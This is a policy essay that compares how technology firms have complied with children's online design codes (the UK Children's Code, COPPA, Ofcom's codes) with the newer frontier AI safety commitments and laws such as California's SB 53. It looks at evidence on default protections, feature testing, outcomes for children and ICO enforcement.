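# What compliance with children's online design codes predicts about AI self-regulation

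## Children's design codes and frontier AI commitments

Children's online design codes are rules about how companies must build the apps, games and websites that children use. The best known is the UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, or Children's Code, which companies have had to follow since September 2021. An older American law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), has limited what companies may do with young children's data since 2000. Since then, large technology firms have changed some products, left others alone and fought some of the rules in court. These responses provide a fair amount of evidence about how such firms act when a government tells them how to build something.

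Rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are much newer than children's design codes. They began in 2023 as promises companies made to governments. Some have since become law, notably in California, where the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. A few firms, such as Google and Meta, are subject to both sets of rules because they run services used by many teenagers and also train advanced AI models. How well compliance with the children's codes predicts compliance with AI rules depends on how similar the two sets of rules are.

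### What a design duty is

A design duty is a legal duty to build a product in a certain way. Many internet laws instead require a company to take down particular content after someone posts it.

Under the seventh standard of the UK's Children's Code, a 14-year-old who opens a social media account should start with a private profile, which strangers cannot see unless she changes the setting. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator that wrote the Code, gives parents nearly the same example in *The Children's code and children's online privacy*. The ICO's reason, given in *Default settings*, is that many children never change the settings they are given. A company may choose a weaker default only if it can show a compelling reason that takes the child's best interests into account.

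The private account is a default protection, which is on from the start. The hidden switch would be an end-user tool, which helps only those who find it and turn it on. The children's digital rights charity 5Rights sorts platform changes into these two categories in *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives*, and treats the move from defaults to tools as shifting responsibility onto the child.

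### The Children's Code

Parliament required the Information Commissioner, under the Data Protection Act 2018, to prepare standards of age-appropriate design, which became the Children's Code. The ICO consulted on a first draft in April 2019, according to its *Background to the Children's Code*. The Code came into force in September 2020, and companies then had a year to comply, the longest transition the ICO could give them.

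Five of the 15 standards in the ICO's *Age appropriate design* (2022) concern settings and data. Privacy settings should be high by default, with location tracking and profiling switched off, and a company should collect as little data as it can and share none without a compelling reason. Under two more standards, a company should not nudge a child towards weaker privacy or use her data in ways research has shown to damage her wellbeing. Three deal with explanation and control, such as privacy terms a child can follow and a visible sign when a parent is monitoring her. One covers connected toys. The remaining four concern how a company makes decisions. It should treat the child's best interests as a primary consideration, assess in writing the risks of its data use, be as sure of its users' ages as those risks warrant, and uphold its own published policies.

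That last item, the sixth standard, lets the ICO hold a platform to the community rules the platform wrote itself. Lawmakers have since built whole AI statutes on the same approach.

The Code covers any online service "likely to be accessed by" people under 18, whether or not the company meant it for them. The ICO reads "likely" as more probable than not, and counts an existing service as covered if children form a substantive and identifiable group of its users. A company that thinks the Code does not apply to it should write down why, and a service unsuitable for children should focus on keeping them out. Parliament chose the broad wording because regimes abroad that covered only services designed for children had left out many services that children used.

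Under section 127 of the Data Protection Act (*The Information Commissioner*, 2018), failing to follow the Code does not by itself make anyone liable, but courts and the ICO must take the Code into account wherever it is relevant. Companies are bound by general data protection law, and a company that ignores the Code will find it harder to show that it handles children's data fairly. If the ICO concludes that a company handles this data unfairly, it can issue a warning, a reprimand, an order to stop, or a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

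Since 5 February 2026, services that children are likely to use have had a statutory duty to take account of "children's higher protection matters" when they design their data handling, according to the official business guide *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*. The law firm A&O Shearman lists these matters in *ICO updates guidance on using children's information*: how best to protect and support children who use the service, the fact that children may understand the risks less well, and the fact that their needs change with age. The ICO says in *Using children’s information* that a company already conforming to the Code is "likely to comply" with the new duty. As of mid-2026, the ICO had not revised the Code.

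The same regulator wrote the rules and checks compliance, and another law provides the penalties for a breach. Companies still have considerable discretion. The ICO calls the standards flexible and says they neither ban nor specifically prescribe, and each company first judges its own risks and what counts as a compelling reason.

### COPPA

Congress passed COPPA in 1998, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, issued the rule implementing it in 2000. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) calls the FTC's 2025 amendments the rule's first major update since 2013.

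Under the *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule*, as it currently stands in the eCFR, a company's central duty is to notify a parent and obtain verifiable consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. Acceptable methods include a signed form, a card payment that alerts the account holder and a call to trained staff. Other duties look more like design rules. A company may not make a game or a prize depend on the child handing over more data than the activity needs, and it may not keep the data indefinitely.

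COPPA and the Children's Code differ most in scope. COPPA covers a service if it is directed to children, which the FTC judges from things like cartoon characters, music, advertising and evidence about the audience. A general-audience service has duties only if it has actual knowledge that it is collecting data from a particular child. COPPA doesn't protect the 14-year-old with the new account, because she is too old. It may not protect her 11-year-old brother either, if he enters a false birth date and the company has no other knowledge of his age.

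The FTC treats a violation as an unfair or deceptive practice. The law firm Revision Legal reports that civil penalties can reach $53,088 per violation, and each event can count as a separate violation.

COPPA also lets an industry group write its own guidelines and apply to the FTC for approval, which the FTC grants only if they protect children at least as well as the main rule. The group must then review each member company at least once a year and discipline those that fall short. Under the eCFR's *Safe harbor programs* provision, the FTC treats a member that follows the guidelines as complying with COPPA's main requirements. BBB National Programs calls the model "co-regulatory" in *Foghorn Whistle Blows*, but it runs one of these safe-harbour programmes and so has an interest in describing them that way.

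### The newer children's regimes

The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* is a separate law with its own regulator, Ofcom, and covers both content and design. Section 49 creates a true presumption of compliance, under which a company that takes the measures recommended in Ofcom's codes of practice counts as having met the duties behind them. A company may choose other measures, but it must then show that they work as well under the law. The children's codes took effect on 25 July 2025. Their measures include strict age checks for pornography and recommendation algorithms that keep harmful material out of children's feeds (White & Case, *UK Online Safety Act*). Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue. Going beyond design, the British government will raise the minimum age for social media accounts to 16 from May 2027, as it announced in *Childhood first* (2026).

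In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires online platforms open to minors to provide a high level of privacy, safety and security. The Act does not specify how, but the European Commission issued detailed guidelines in 2025, which include making accounts private by default. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess their risks each year and pay independent auditors to examine the results. The Commission supervises these platforms and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

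California passed the first American state design code in 2022, borrowing heavily from the British model, and Maryland, Nebraska and Vermont followed. State attorneys general enforce these laws. California and Maryland also require companies to write assessments of the risks their products pose to children. The trade group NetChoice sued to block California's act before it took effect. In the summer of 2026, the House of Representatives passed a federal package, the KIDS Act. *The House Passed The KIDS Act—The Senate Should Reject It* (McKinney, 2026) sets out the objections of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

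### From promises to law in frontier AI

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, with help from outside experts, and to protect the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The White House and the companies settled the wording between them. Nobody was assigned to check compliance, and the commitments set no penalty for breaking them, although a company that misleads the public about its conduct can still face action under ordinary consumer-protection law.

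The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Sixteen companies signed initially. Each promised to publish a safety framework describing how it would assess and limit severe risks from its models, to name the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and to hold back a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The governments set the general terms and left the details to the companies, and again no one had the power to inspect or punish them.

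Anthropic had already published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework just before the Seoul summit. A typical framework lists abilities that would be dangerous, such as expert help with a biological weapon, and sets out tests for them and matching safeguards. The company writes the framework, judges its own compliance, and can change the rules. Outside testers take part on terms the company agrees to.

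SB 53 made these documents a legal requirement for some developers. As Kumayama, Levi and colleagues explain in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, the law's heaviest duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must write, publish and implement a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in ways such as assisting with weapons or escaping its developer's control. The framework must cover certain topics, including the use of third parties to assess risks, but the company decides what to do about each.

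Checking compliance falls partly to the state and partly to employees. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, and the law protects employees who raise the alarm from retaliation. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company fails to publish, to report or to follow its own framework. Kumayama and colleagues point out that the law creates no new liability for harm that an AI system causes.

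*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents this as a deliberate bargain. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to design the safeguards and gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. According to the report, New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places binding duties on providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Independent experts drafted it in a process run by the Commission's AI Office, with around a thousand participants. Signing is optional, but providers that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties. A company that signs the chapter on safety and security must write its own framework, including its own criteria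 for acceptable risk, and give it to the AI Office. Under the Act, the Commission could fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from August 2026.

### A scale from self-regulation to regulator-written rules

All these regimes can be compared on a four-step scale, based on who writes the rules and how they are enforced.

| | Children's services | Frontier AI |
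|---|---|---|
| Pure self-regulation | Platforms' own safety pledges, where no law backs them | White House and Seoul commitments; safety frameworks outside the reach of any statute |
| Industry rules approved by a regulator | COPPA safe-harbour programmes | No major example |
| Company-written rules backed by law | Standard 6 of the Children's Code; company risk assessments under the Digital Services Act and some state codes | SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois; the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice |
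| Rules written by a regulator or legislature | The rest of the Children's Code; the main COPPA rule; Ofcom's codes | Reporting deadlines and other procedural duties |

Some of these placements are arguable. The EU Code of Practice fits best where it is because the company still makes the most important decision, how much risk is too much, but it could sit a step lower in the table because outside experts wrote its long and fairly detailed text. The Digital Services Act straddles two steps for much the same reason. A framework can also change class without any change to its text. Once SB 53 applied, a document that OpenAI or Anthropic had published as a promise in 2023 became the kind of document that an attorney general can enforce.

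The scale also doesn't measure strictness. A regulator can write a lenient rule, and a company could in principle write itself a strict one. The Children's Code is itself more lenient in places than it looks, because it often says "should" and allows exceptions for compelling reasons. But it matters a great deal who writes the standard. When the ICO asks whether a 14-year-old's account was private by default, it applies a standard the company did not choose. If the California attorney general asks whether a developer followed its own framework, the developer chose most of the standard, knowing that a vaguer promise would be harder to break.

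Most frontier AI rules with legal force belong to the third class. The record on children's codes comes mainly from the fourth, with a smaller but long-running American part in the second. Some of the same firms are involved in both areas, and in both a company has to pay for a safeguard that mostly benefits other people. What can we predict about AI from the children's record?

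## Three meanings of compliance: announced changes, conformity and outcomes

The answer depends first on what "compliance" means, because the record on children's codes looks much better by some measures than by others. An announced change is a product or policy change that a company has made public, whether or not anyone has checked that it works. Conformity means that a product meets the text of a rule when someone outside the company examines it. An outcome is what happens to the people the rule is supposed to protect. Anyone can count announcements online, but testing conformity takes time and test accounts, and measuring outcomes usually takes a large survey or data that only the company holds.

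In July 2021 Instagram began making new accounts for under-16s private by default. In September 2024 its owner, Meta, announced Teen Accounts, a package of default protections under which a child under 16 needs a parent's permission to make their account public. Both count as announced changes, and the private default also does well on conformity. The Children's Code asks for high privacy by default, and when researchers tested Teen Accounts for Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), changing the privacy setting did require a parent's approval.

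The outcome is less reassuring, because a private account keeps strangers from seeing a girl's posts but doesn't stop Instagram from suggesting people for her to follow. The researchers' teenage test accounts kept receiving suggestions of adults they did not know, some of them in other countries. Once a teenager follows an adult, that adult can message her. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) cites internal Meta statistics from American lawsuits, according to which Instagram recommended adult groomers to nearly 2 million minors in three months of 2023. The plaintiffs' lawyers chose that figure, and it covers all minors, whatever their privacy settings. Still, it suggests how a default can comply with the Code while strangers reach the child by another route.

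### What the companies announced

The fullest count of announced changes is in *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (Wood, 2024), by Steve Wood, a former deputy commissioner at the ICO. Wood searched the websites of Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap for changes relevant to children's privacy or safety and found 128 between 2017 and early 2024. Meta announced 61 of them, TikTok 31, Google 25 and Snap 11. The companies announced 42 in 2021, the year the Children's Code took effect, more than in any other year.

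Wood sorted the changes into four types. About half, 63, were defaults, such as private accounts or location history that stays off for under-18s. Another 37 were end-user tools, 21 provided information, such as a privacy notice written for children, and 7 provided support, such as a way to report another user. Before 2021 the companies mostly added tools. Only 12 of the 63 defaults came before that year, and 25 came during it.

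More than 40% of the changes dealt with harmful content. Only 16 dealt mainly with risky contact from other people, and four with children's own conduct, such as bullying. Children often need help after something goes wrong in these last two areas, but Wood found few new support measures for either.

The totals have several limits, most of which Wood acknowledges. A single announcement may cover one small setting or the redesign of a whole service. A company that started with weak protections also has more to announce, so Meta's 61 changes are not evidence that Instagram is safer than Snapchat. The count also omits changes that companies made without telling the public, including a few major ones that Wood's team heard about. Wood wrote to 50 companies to ask what they had changed, but only eight replied, and their answers were incomplete.

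The announcements also give little evidence of why companies made the changes. Only five mentioned a law, and none of those five mentioned the Children's Code. Wood inferred the Code's influence from the timing and nature of the changes. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how many of the changes would have happened anyway. The ICO has taken up that question in its own impact review.

The Digital Futures for Children centre, which commissioned the report, had an interest in the result. It is a joint project of the London School of Economics (LSE) and 5Rights. Baroness Kidron, who founded and chairs 5Rights, conceived the Children's Code and co-wrote the report's foreword. Wood had worked for the regulator that issued the Code. These ties matter more for the conclusion that regulation was driving the changes than for the count of changes, because an annex lists every change with a link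 to the announcement.

Children and Screens, an American research institute, separately counted 91 product and policy changes following the Code. Its list covered YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat, Instagram, Amazon's marketplace and Google Search, and used its own categories, including one for time management. It probably overlaps heavily with Wood's list, so adding the two totals would count many changes twice. Both lists show that the large platforms announced many changes around this time.

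A safety feature that a company announces may not be available to users or reduce risk. *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (Ma, Geissler and colleagues, 2025) examined 352 press releases and safety articles that YouTube, TikTok, Meta and Snapchat published between 2019 and 2024. It found mismatches between what the companies said they had introduced and what users could get, as well as unclear or inconsistent accounts of how features worked. The companies also offered little evidence that the features reduced risk once in place.

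### The shift from defaults to tools

For his second report, published in May 2026, Wood used public sources and direct requests to record 108 changes between 2024 and 2026 across 70 platforms, including games and AI chatbots. Only five platforms replied to him this time, and 5Rights Foundation notes that several large ones said they lacked the resources. The totals of 128 and 108 are not directly comparable, because the first report covered four companies over about seven years and the second covered 70 platforms over about two.

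End-user tools, especially parental controls, replaced defaults as the largest category of changes at Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat. LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026) calls this a reversal of the earlier trend and adds that there is little independently audited evidence on how many people use such tools or whether they work. Defaults were still the largest category on the other platforms where Wood found changes, mainly because many services had introduced age checks.

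The available evidence on take-up comes mostly from American lawsuits, and it shows very low use. In March 2025, 0.38% of Instagram's young American users were enrolled in parental supervision, according to statements by Meta that Chapman and Steinberg found in an expert report. On Facebook the figure was 0.15% of minors. Before Instagram launched Take a Break, an optional reminder to stop scrolling, Meta predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use it, and only 0.4% turned it on. Android Authority reports that a data scientist later testified that the figure was 0.2% or less. Meta had earlier said publicly that about 90% of teenagers who used tools like this one kept them on. That could be true despite the low take-up, but parents could not learn from it how few teenagers had the feature on.

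These figures come from documents that one side in a lawsuit selected. Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) accuses the plaintiffs' lawyers of citing the company's internal documents selectively to build a misleading story. This is a fair warning about the documents on motive, but a weaker objection to a take-up rate, which Meta could correct by publishing a better figure.

5Rights Foundation argues in *Regulation is making digital spaces safer for children* that the big platforms have shifted from new defaults to optional extras, leaving in place the default practices that are risky for children and profitable for companies. In *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, Posos Devrani (2026) also sees a dilution of safety by design, but offers another possible explanation for the shift. The four companies may have already built most of their defaults, while newer entrants are now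 doing what the big four did years ago.

The second reading has some support, because Wood counted new changes rather than the protections in force. Instagram's private-account default has protected children since 2021, but it adds nothing to a count that starts in 2024. A company that had already finished its defaults would have mostly tools left to announce. Changes also differ in size. Teen Accounts switched on a whole set of protections at once in September 2024, but a tally could record that launch as one change, the same as a minor new option for parents.

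But several important defaults were still missing, at least at Meta. George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on Instagram's safety features in 2022 and 2023, testified in August 2026 about Quiet Mode, which mutes notifications. According to the Australian broadcaster SBS, he said that Meta's leadership did not approve turning it on by default for younger teenagers, and that making the safety features default would have had a "notable negative impact" on engagement. Meta has since agreed to some of these defaults in a settlement with American state attorneys general. Notifications will be muted during school hours, for example, but teenagers or their parents will have to opt in to a feed that Meta's algorithms do not personalise. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, where Chapman is deputy director, welcomed the new time limits but criticised the settlement for leaving personalised feeds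 on by default.

There is a little evidence of the same pressure at TikTok. Chapman and Steinberg report that its leadership at first required new screen-time tools to reduce usage by no more than 5%. In July 2026 the UK government announced new default protections for 16- and 17-year-olds, covering infinite scroll and overnight use, which suggests that platforms had not already dealt with the problem.

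The "already built" reading probably explains only part of the shift. Many of the missing defaults would have reduced the time teenagers spend on the app, which is what an advertising business sells. But Meta adopted private accounts even though it had discussed "friending losses" and falling engagement from more private settings in internal documents. The expected loss of engagement therefore doesn't by itself determine whether a company will accept a default.

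### Testing whether the features work

The fullest independent test of teenage safety features covers only Instagram. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer who has testified against the company in Congress, ran the first round in March 2025. Researchers from Cybersecurity for Democracy, a group at New York University and Northeastern University, worked with him on a second round that June and July. They started with Meta's list of 53 safety announcements and excluded six, two because testing them would have meant uploading harmful material and four because the researchers did not consider them safety features.

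For the other 47 features, the testers set up accounts posing as teenagers, supervising parents and hostile strangers, then recorded their screens as they tried to use each feature or get around it. A feature got a red rating if Meta had removed it, or if a user could get past it by accident or with less than three minutes of effort. A yellow feature worked but had a serious limitation. A green feature had to work, be on by default, prevent harm rather than just reduce it, and make the wider platform safer.

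Fairplay reports 30 red ratings (64%), nine yellow (19%) and eight green (17%). Nine of the red features never appeared during testing and seemed discontinued, and the testers could easily get past most of the others. All eight features on sensitive content were rated red. Instagram blocked certain searches about self-harm, for instance, but a misspelling or a half-typed phrase could still bring up accounts promoting self-harm.

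In one of the failures, the product clearly did not match the announcement. In March 2021 Instagram said that adults would no longer be able to start private chats with teenagers who did not follow them. Four years later, an adult test account could start such a chat by replying to a teenager's Story, a post that disappears after a day. Meta had fixed the fault by the second round of tests, but it had not removed the conversations that the testers had started this way, and the teenage accounts received no warning.

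Fairplay concludes that only about one in five tools worked effectively and as described. But under the testers' own rules, a yellow feature also had to work as described, and yellow and green together make up 17 of the 47 tools, or 36%. An optional tool could not get a green rating even if it worked perfectly. This is a sensible way to judge safety, since few teenagers switch such tools on, but it sets a higher standard than conformity.

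Also, the testers compared Instagram with Meta's public descriptions, not with the Children's Code or any other legal text, so a red rating doesn't prove a breach. Fairplay and two of its partners, the Molly Rose Foundation and ParentsSOS, campaign for stricter laws, although Cybersecurity for Democracy took no part in the sections calling for them. Even if readers discount the yellow category and the campaigning, the finding that nearly two thirds of the features on Meta's own list were gone or easy to get around still needs an explanation.

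Meta rejected the findings and said the report misrepresented its work on teenage safety, according to TribLive. Antigone Davis, its global head of safety, told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that she disagreed with the method and that the safeguards "do work". She said Meta's own research and other research showed teenagers seeing less harmful content through Teen Accounts.

Davis and Béjar could both be right. Most teenagers may never misspell a blocked search term, and a filter that a determined user can get around in three minutes might still reduce how much harmful material the average user sees. The testers say they did not measure how often teenagers come across such material. Davis's claim was about outcomes, so a test of features can't refute it, and outsiders can't confirm it without published data.

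Other tests have covered what the platforms show to teenage accounts. In 2025 the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, opened an Instagram account posing as a 15-year-old girl and judged 97% of the short videos recommended to it likely to be harmful, particularly in large amounts. Meta objected that the methodology was limited. The computer scientist Laura Edelson, who also worked on the Béjar test, compared feeds for imaginary users aged 13 and 23. According to Ma and colleagues, she found that Instagram's videos were about equally suggestive for both ages, while TikTok showed the 13-year-old less explicit material than the adult. A test needs accounts of both ages to show whether a platform treats children differently from adults.

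### What children still encounter

British evidence on outcomes has improved because Ofcom studied children's experiences before and after its children's codes took effect in July 2025. In the study it published in 2026, 73% of children aged 11 to 17 recalled seeing at least one kind of harmful content within a four-week period, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms*. They named TikTok most often, followed by YouTube, Instagram and Snapchat.

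That figure is high for a country with two sets of rules in force, so it is hard to argue that the announced changes have solved the problem. It is weaker evidence that the rules have had no effect. Children's memories are imperfect, the figure does not distinguish one upsetting video from a daily stream of them, and a popular service will come up more often because more children use it. The codes had also been in force for less than a year. Measuring their effect would require knowing what children would have seen without them, which a before-and-after survey can estimate only roughly.

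The British charity Internet Matters surveyed families soon after the same codes took effect. Posos Devrani reports that about a third of the children said they had bypassed an age check, and more than a quarter of parents said they had let their child do so. Children can therefore still get past an age check on a platform that has installed one and conforms to the code.

Companies often publish a different kind of number, which measures their own activity. In its risk assessment under the Digital Services Act, Meta reported that Facebook removed 4.6 million pieces of content for breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation in the first quarter of 2025. Chapman and Steinberg ask whether that is a lot or a little, which is impossible to tell without knowing how much remained and how many children saw it. A rising total could mean better detection or more abuse.

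More useful data exists inside the companies. An internal Instagram presentation that surfaced in the American litigation estimated that 11.7% of American teenage users, about 1.5 million people, showed at least one sign of problematic late-night use. It also found that notifications triggered a third of teenagers' sessions between midnight and 4 am. A regulator could use data like this to check whether muting notifications at night had any effect. Chapman and Steinberg point out that Meta's assessments for the European Commission don't examine whether notifications lead to longer or problematic use.

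### Does a code become a ceiling?

If a service can conform to a code without achieving the outcomes the code is meant to produce, it matters which of the two the law rewards. The presumption of compliance in section 49 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* rewards conformity with Ofcom's codes. Posos Devrani argues that the presumption turns the codes into "ceilings rather than floors" and should be removed, which Wood's second report also recommends.

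The argument is that a code listing specific measures gives companies a legal incentive to stick to the list, even if they know that children are still coming to harm. Suppose a code lists ten measures, and a company finds evidence in its own data that an eleventh would protect children better than any of them. The company gains no legal protection by adding it, and may lose some advertising revenue. If it wants to replace one of the ten with something better, it has to show that the substitute works at least as well, whereas a company that copies the list doesn't have to show anything.

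Posos Devrani sees the big platforms' turn to parental controls as a sign of this, with companies moving their effort to whatever is easiest to document. This part of her case is less convincing. The shift appears in a count that begins in 2024, but the children's codes took effect only in July 2025. Smaller platforms operate under the same presumption, yet changes to default settings were still their most common kind. The Children's Code, which also applied to the big four throughout, carries no such presumption. If companies were doing only what Ofcom's codes list, we would expect them to concentrate on measures such as age checks and safer recommendation algorithms. Many platforms have introduced age checks and named the Act as the reason, which fits the ceiling argument better than the turn to parental controls does.

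The arguments for the presumption are legal certainty and cost. A duty to keep children safe is vague, and a company that can't tell in advance what will satisfy it may do too little or block lawful material as a precaution. A small games studio can work through a list of measures but can't easily pay lawyers and researchers to prove that a design of its own is good enough. Ofcom also saves effort, since it can check whether a measure is in place without having to prove in each case that the company's overall approach failed. Removing the presumption would probably hurt small firms more than Meta or Google, which can afford the lawyers and researchers.

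The ceiling can also rise, because Ofcom can add measures to a code, and companies that want to keep the presumption then have to adopt them. The first codes on illegal content came into force in March 2025. By June 2026 the UK government was presenting a second set of draft amendments, according to its *Explanatory memorandum draft amendments no 2 to the illegal content codes*. Updating the codes answers the objection only if Ofcom learns about better measures reasonably quickly, and the companies hold most of the data it would need.

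Companies sometimes promise more than the law requires. Ofcom's *Tech firms' responses to our call for action to protect children* records that all the services Ofcom wrote to in 2026, except TikTok, agreed to notify it whenever they update their risk assessments, which the Act does not require. They agreed after Ofcom publicly demanded action, and for now these promises count only as announced changes.

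A narrower reform would limit the presumption to measures that independent testers have shown to work, which might keep most of its benefit. Small firms would still have a list to follow, and a company could no longer satisfy the law with a feature that a 14-year-old can get around in three minutes. Wood's proposal for independent testing and certification could supply the results, but someone would have to pay for the testing, and the presumption is attractive partly because it is quick and cheap to use. Testing would make it less so.

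## Which platform changes the UK code caused

Even if a company announces a safeguard and it works, the Children's Code may not have caused it. Estimating how much of a change is due to the Code requires comparing what the company did with what it would have done without the Code. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so any estimate rests partly on a guess.

Often the Code only makes a change happen sooner. If an app made teenagers' profiles private in 2021 because of the Code, but would have done so in 2023 anyway, the Code caused two years of private profiles. That matters a lot to someone who was 14 in 2021 but makes no difference to someone who turned 14 in 2024, when profiles would have been private anyway.

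The cause of the changes also affects what they can be used to predict about AI. Changes that companies made because of a legal duty are evidence of how they respond to law, while changes made mainly in reaction to newspapers and senators are evidence of how they respond to public pressure, which AI companies face with or without a statute.

### The changes of summer 2021

The first evidence that the Code caused platform changes is their timing. Three rival companies announced similar changes within about two weeks, shortly before the legal deadline to comply on 2 September 2021. On 27 July Instagram announced its private default for under-16s and said advertisers could no longer target under-18s by their interests. On 10 August Google said it would turn off autoplay on YouTube by default for teenagers and make their uploads private by default. Two days later TikTok said it would stop sending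 teenagers notifications late in the evening and would turn off direct messages by default for new users aged 16 and 17.

The ages of the users affected are also consistent with the Code having caused the changes. The Code gave companies a reason to change a 17-year-old's settings, which no US federal law did at the time. COPPA covers only children under 13.

But the companies were under other pressure that year. In March 2021 members of Congress questioned the heads of Facebook, Google and Twitter, partly about children. In May, 44 American attorneys general urged Facebook to drop its plan for an Instagram for under-13s. The European Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and the British government published a draft Online Safety Bill in May 2021. A company facing this pressure and expecting new laws might sensibly have decided to deal with teenage privacy once,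 for every country.

The most famous scandal, the Facebook leak, came too late to explain the changes platforms made that summer. The Wall Street Journal began publishing the company's leaked research on teenagers in mid-September 2021, and the whistleblower Frances Haugen testified to the Senate in October. Those events may have prompted some of the changes later in the year, so Wood's total of 42 changes for 2021 probably includes some caused by the leak as well as some caused by the Code.

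The Code's deadline explains why companies acted in late July and August, which general pressure does not. The Code probably set the date and influenced which ages the changes covered, while the other pressures made the companies more willing to act at all. Nobody knows how much they would have changed by, say, 2023 without the Code.

### The regulator's second push

In April 2024 the ICO launched its Children's Code Strategy, a two-year programme to make social media and video platforms follow the Code more closely. The strategy gives more direct evidence of what the Code caused than the dates of the 2021 changes do, because the ICO contacted companies one by one and recorded what they did next. But this evidence covers only changes made after that contact, so a platform that had made its accounts private in 2021 because of the Code would count in 2024 as needing no change.

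The ICO chose 34 platforms and had staff open accounts posing as children of different ages to see what settings a child would get. It looked at six risks. Two were that recommender systems, the software that chooses what appears in a user's feed, might show children more harmful material or keep them on the app too long. The other four were targeted advertising, public profiles, location sharing and the unlawful use of data from under-13s.

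The fullest account of what followed is the ICO's interim impact review from November 2025, *Children's code strategy* (2025). The programme drew on 45 staff from 12 departments, equal to about 22 people working full time. Staff engaged with 32 platforms and raised concerns with 17. They sent 24 platforms a written request for information, and 23 replied. They also invited two platforms to have their recommender systems audited voluntarily. Both refused but agreed to explain in conversation how the systems worked. Staff sent four platforms a legally binding information notice.

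By the end of May 2025, eight platforms had made changes following this work. The ICO estimates that the changes affected at least 747,000 British children, or 6% of those aged 3 to 17. Among 13- to 17-year-olds, the share was 13%. These figures count children who use a platform that changed something, so a child who now sees an extra pop-up counts as much as one whose profile has become private. The figures are too low to include a change at YouTube or TikTok, which most British teenagers use, so the strategy's early results came mainly from smaller services.

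The ICO's own economists wrote the review of its work, drawing on monitoring data, workshops with the staff who had run the programme, and interviews with three platforms. The staff were relatively confident that most of the changes were at least partly due to their work, and each area's lead judged the effect of their own area. The ICO acknowledges that this was an internal exercise and plans to commission outside research for the final version if it has the budget.

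Platforms are also biased sources on why they made changes. A company speaking to its regulator has a reason to please it by saying the contact was useful. But it also has a reason to insist that it was going to act anyway, because otherwise it would be admitting that its product fell short until the regulator intervened. According to the ICO, some platforms did not want to attribute their changes to it publicly.

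The programme's design makes it harder to tell which changes the code caused. The ICO contacted almost every platform on its list, which left no real comparison group. It also misjudged some platforms' starting points. Thirteen platforms turned out to have good practice already in at least one area, but the ICO had rated ten of them amber or red for that area.

Thirteen of the 32 platforms had made or were planning changes in an area the ICO had not contacted them about. The ICO calls this deterrence, meaning that companies anticipated the programme and made changes in advance. Some staff did observe this, and a platform might well act before the regulator publishes a table naming it, as the ICO did in March 2025. But we would also expect these changes if Ofcom, foreign regulators or worried parents were the real cause.

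That table also makes it harder to treat bad publicity as a rival explanation. When the ICO told platforms that it would publish its observations, conversations sped up, including with some platforms that had ignored earlier approaches. The threat of embarrassment partly explains the change, but the regulator made that threat.

### Results by type of duty

The ICO broke down its results by area as of 31 May 2025, treating the two recommender risks as one.

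| Area | Platforms engaged | Made changes | Planning changes | No change needed | Talks continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender systems | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Targeted advertising | 21 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Private profiles by default | 21 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Location sharing | 13 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Age assurance | 12 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

The few platforms missing from the last four columns had left the UK or dropped out of the ICO's scope. Four platforms made changes in advertising and four in private profiles. In each area, the ICO could not attribute one platform's changes to its strategy, which leaves three attributable cases. That is three of the 15 platforms the ICO had not already cleared on advertising, and three of the 18 it had not already cleared on profiles.

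These numbers are modest for a year's work by 22 people, but they leave out the platforms that had promised to change. Most of the promises about profiles seem to have been kept. The ICO's next report, *Children's Code Strategy progress update* (2025), covers 12 platforms whose default privacy settings the regulator had questioned. Dailymotion, Hoop, Twitch and Viber had done what it asked, and Vero and WeAre8 had done part of it. Soda, Vimeo and Wizz showed that their practice was already good. BeFriend and Flickr restricted their services to adults in their terms, and Triller was unavailable in the UK. By then the ICO counted 11 platforms that had made improvements under the strategy as a whole.

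Some gaps in the table exist because platforms were already doing better than the ICO had expected. Its testers found no platform that shared a child's precise location by default. Many platforms showed children no advertising, or only advertising matched to the page they were viewing. Some smaller platforms had stayed out of advertising to children because they did not feel equipped to meet the rules. A count of changes does not include this effect of regulation, because these platforms had never built advertising for children that they would then have had to remove.

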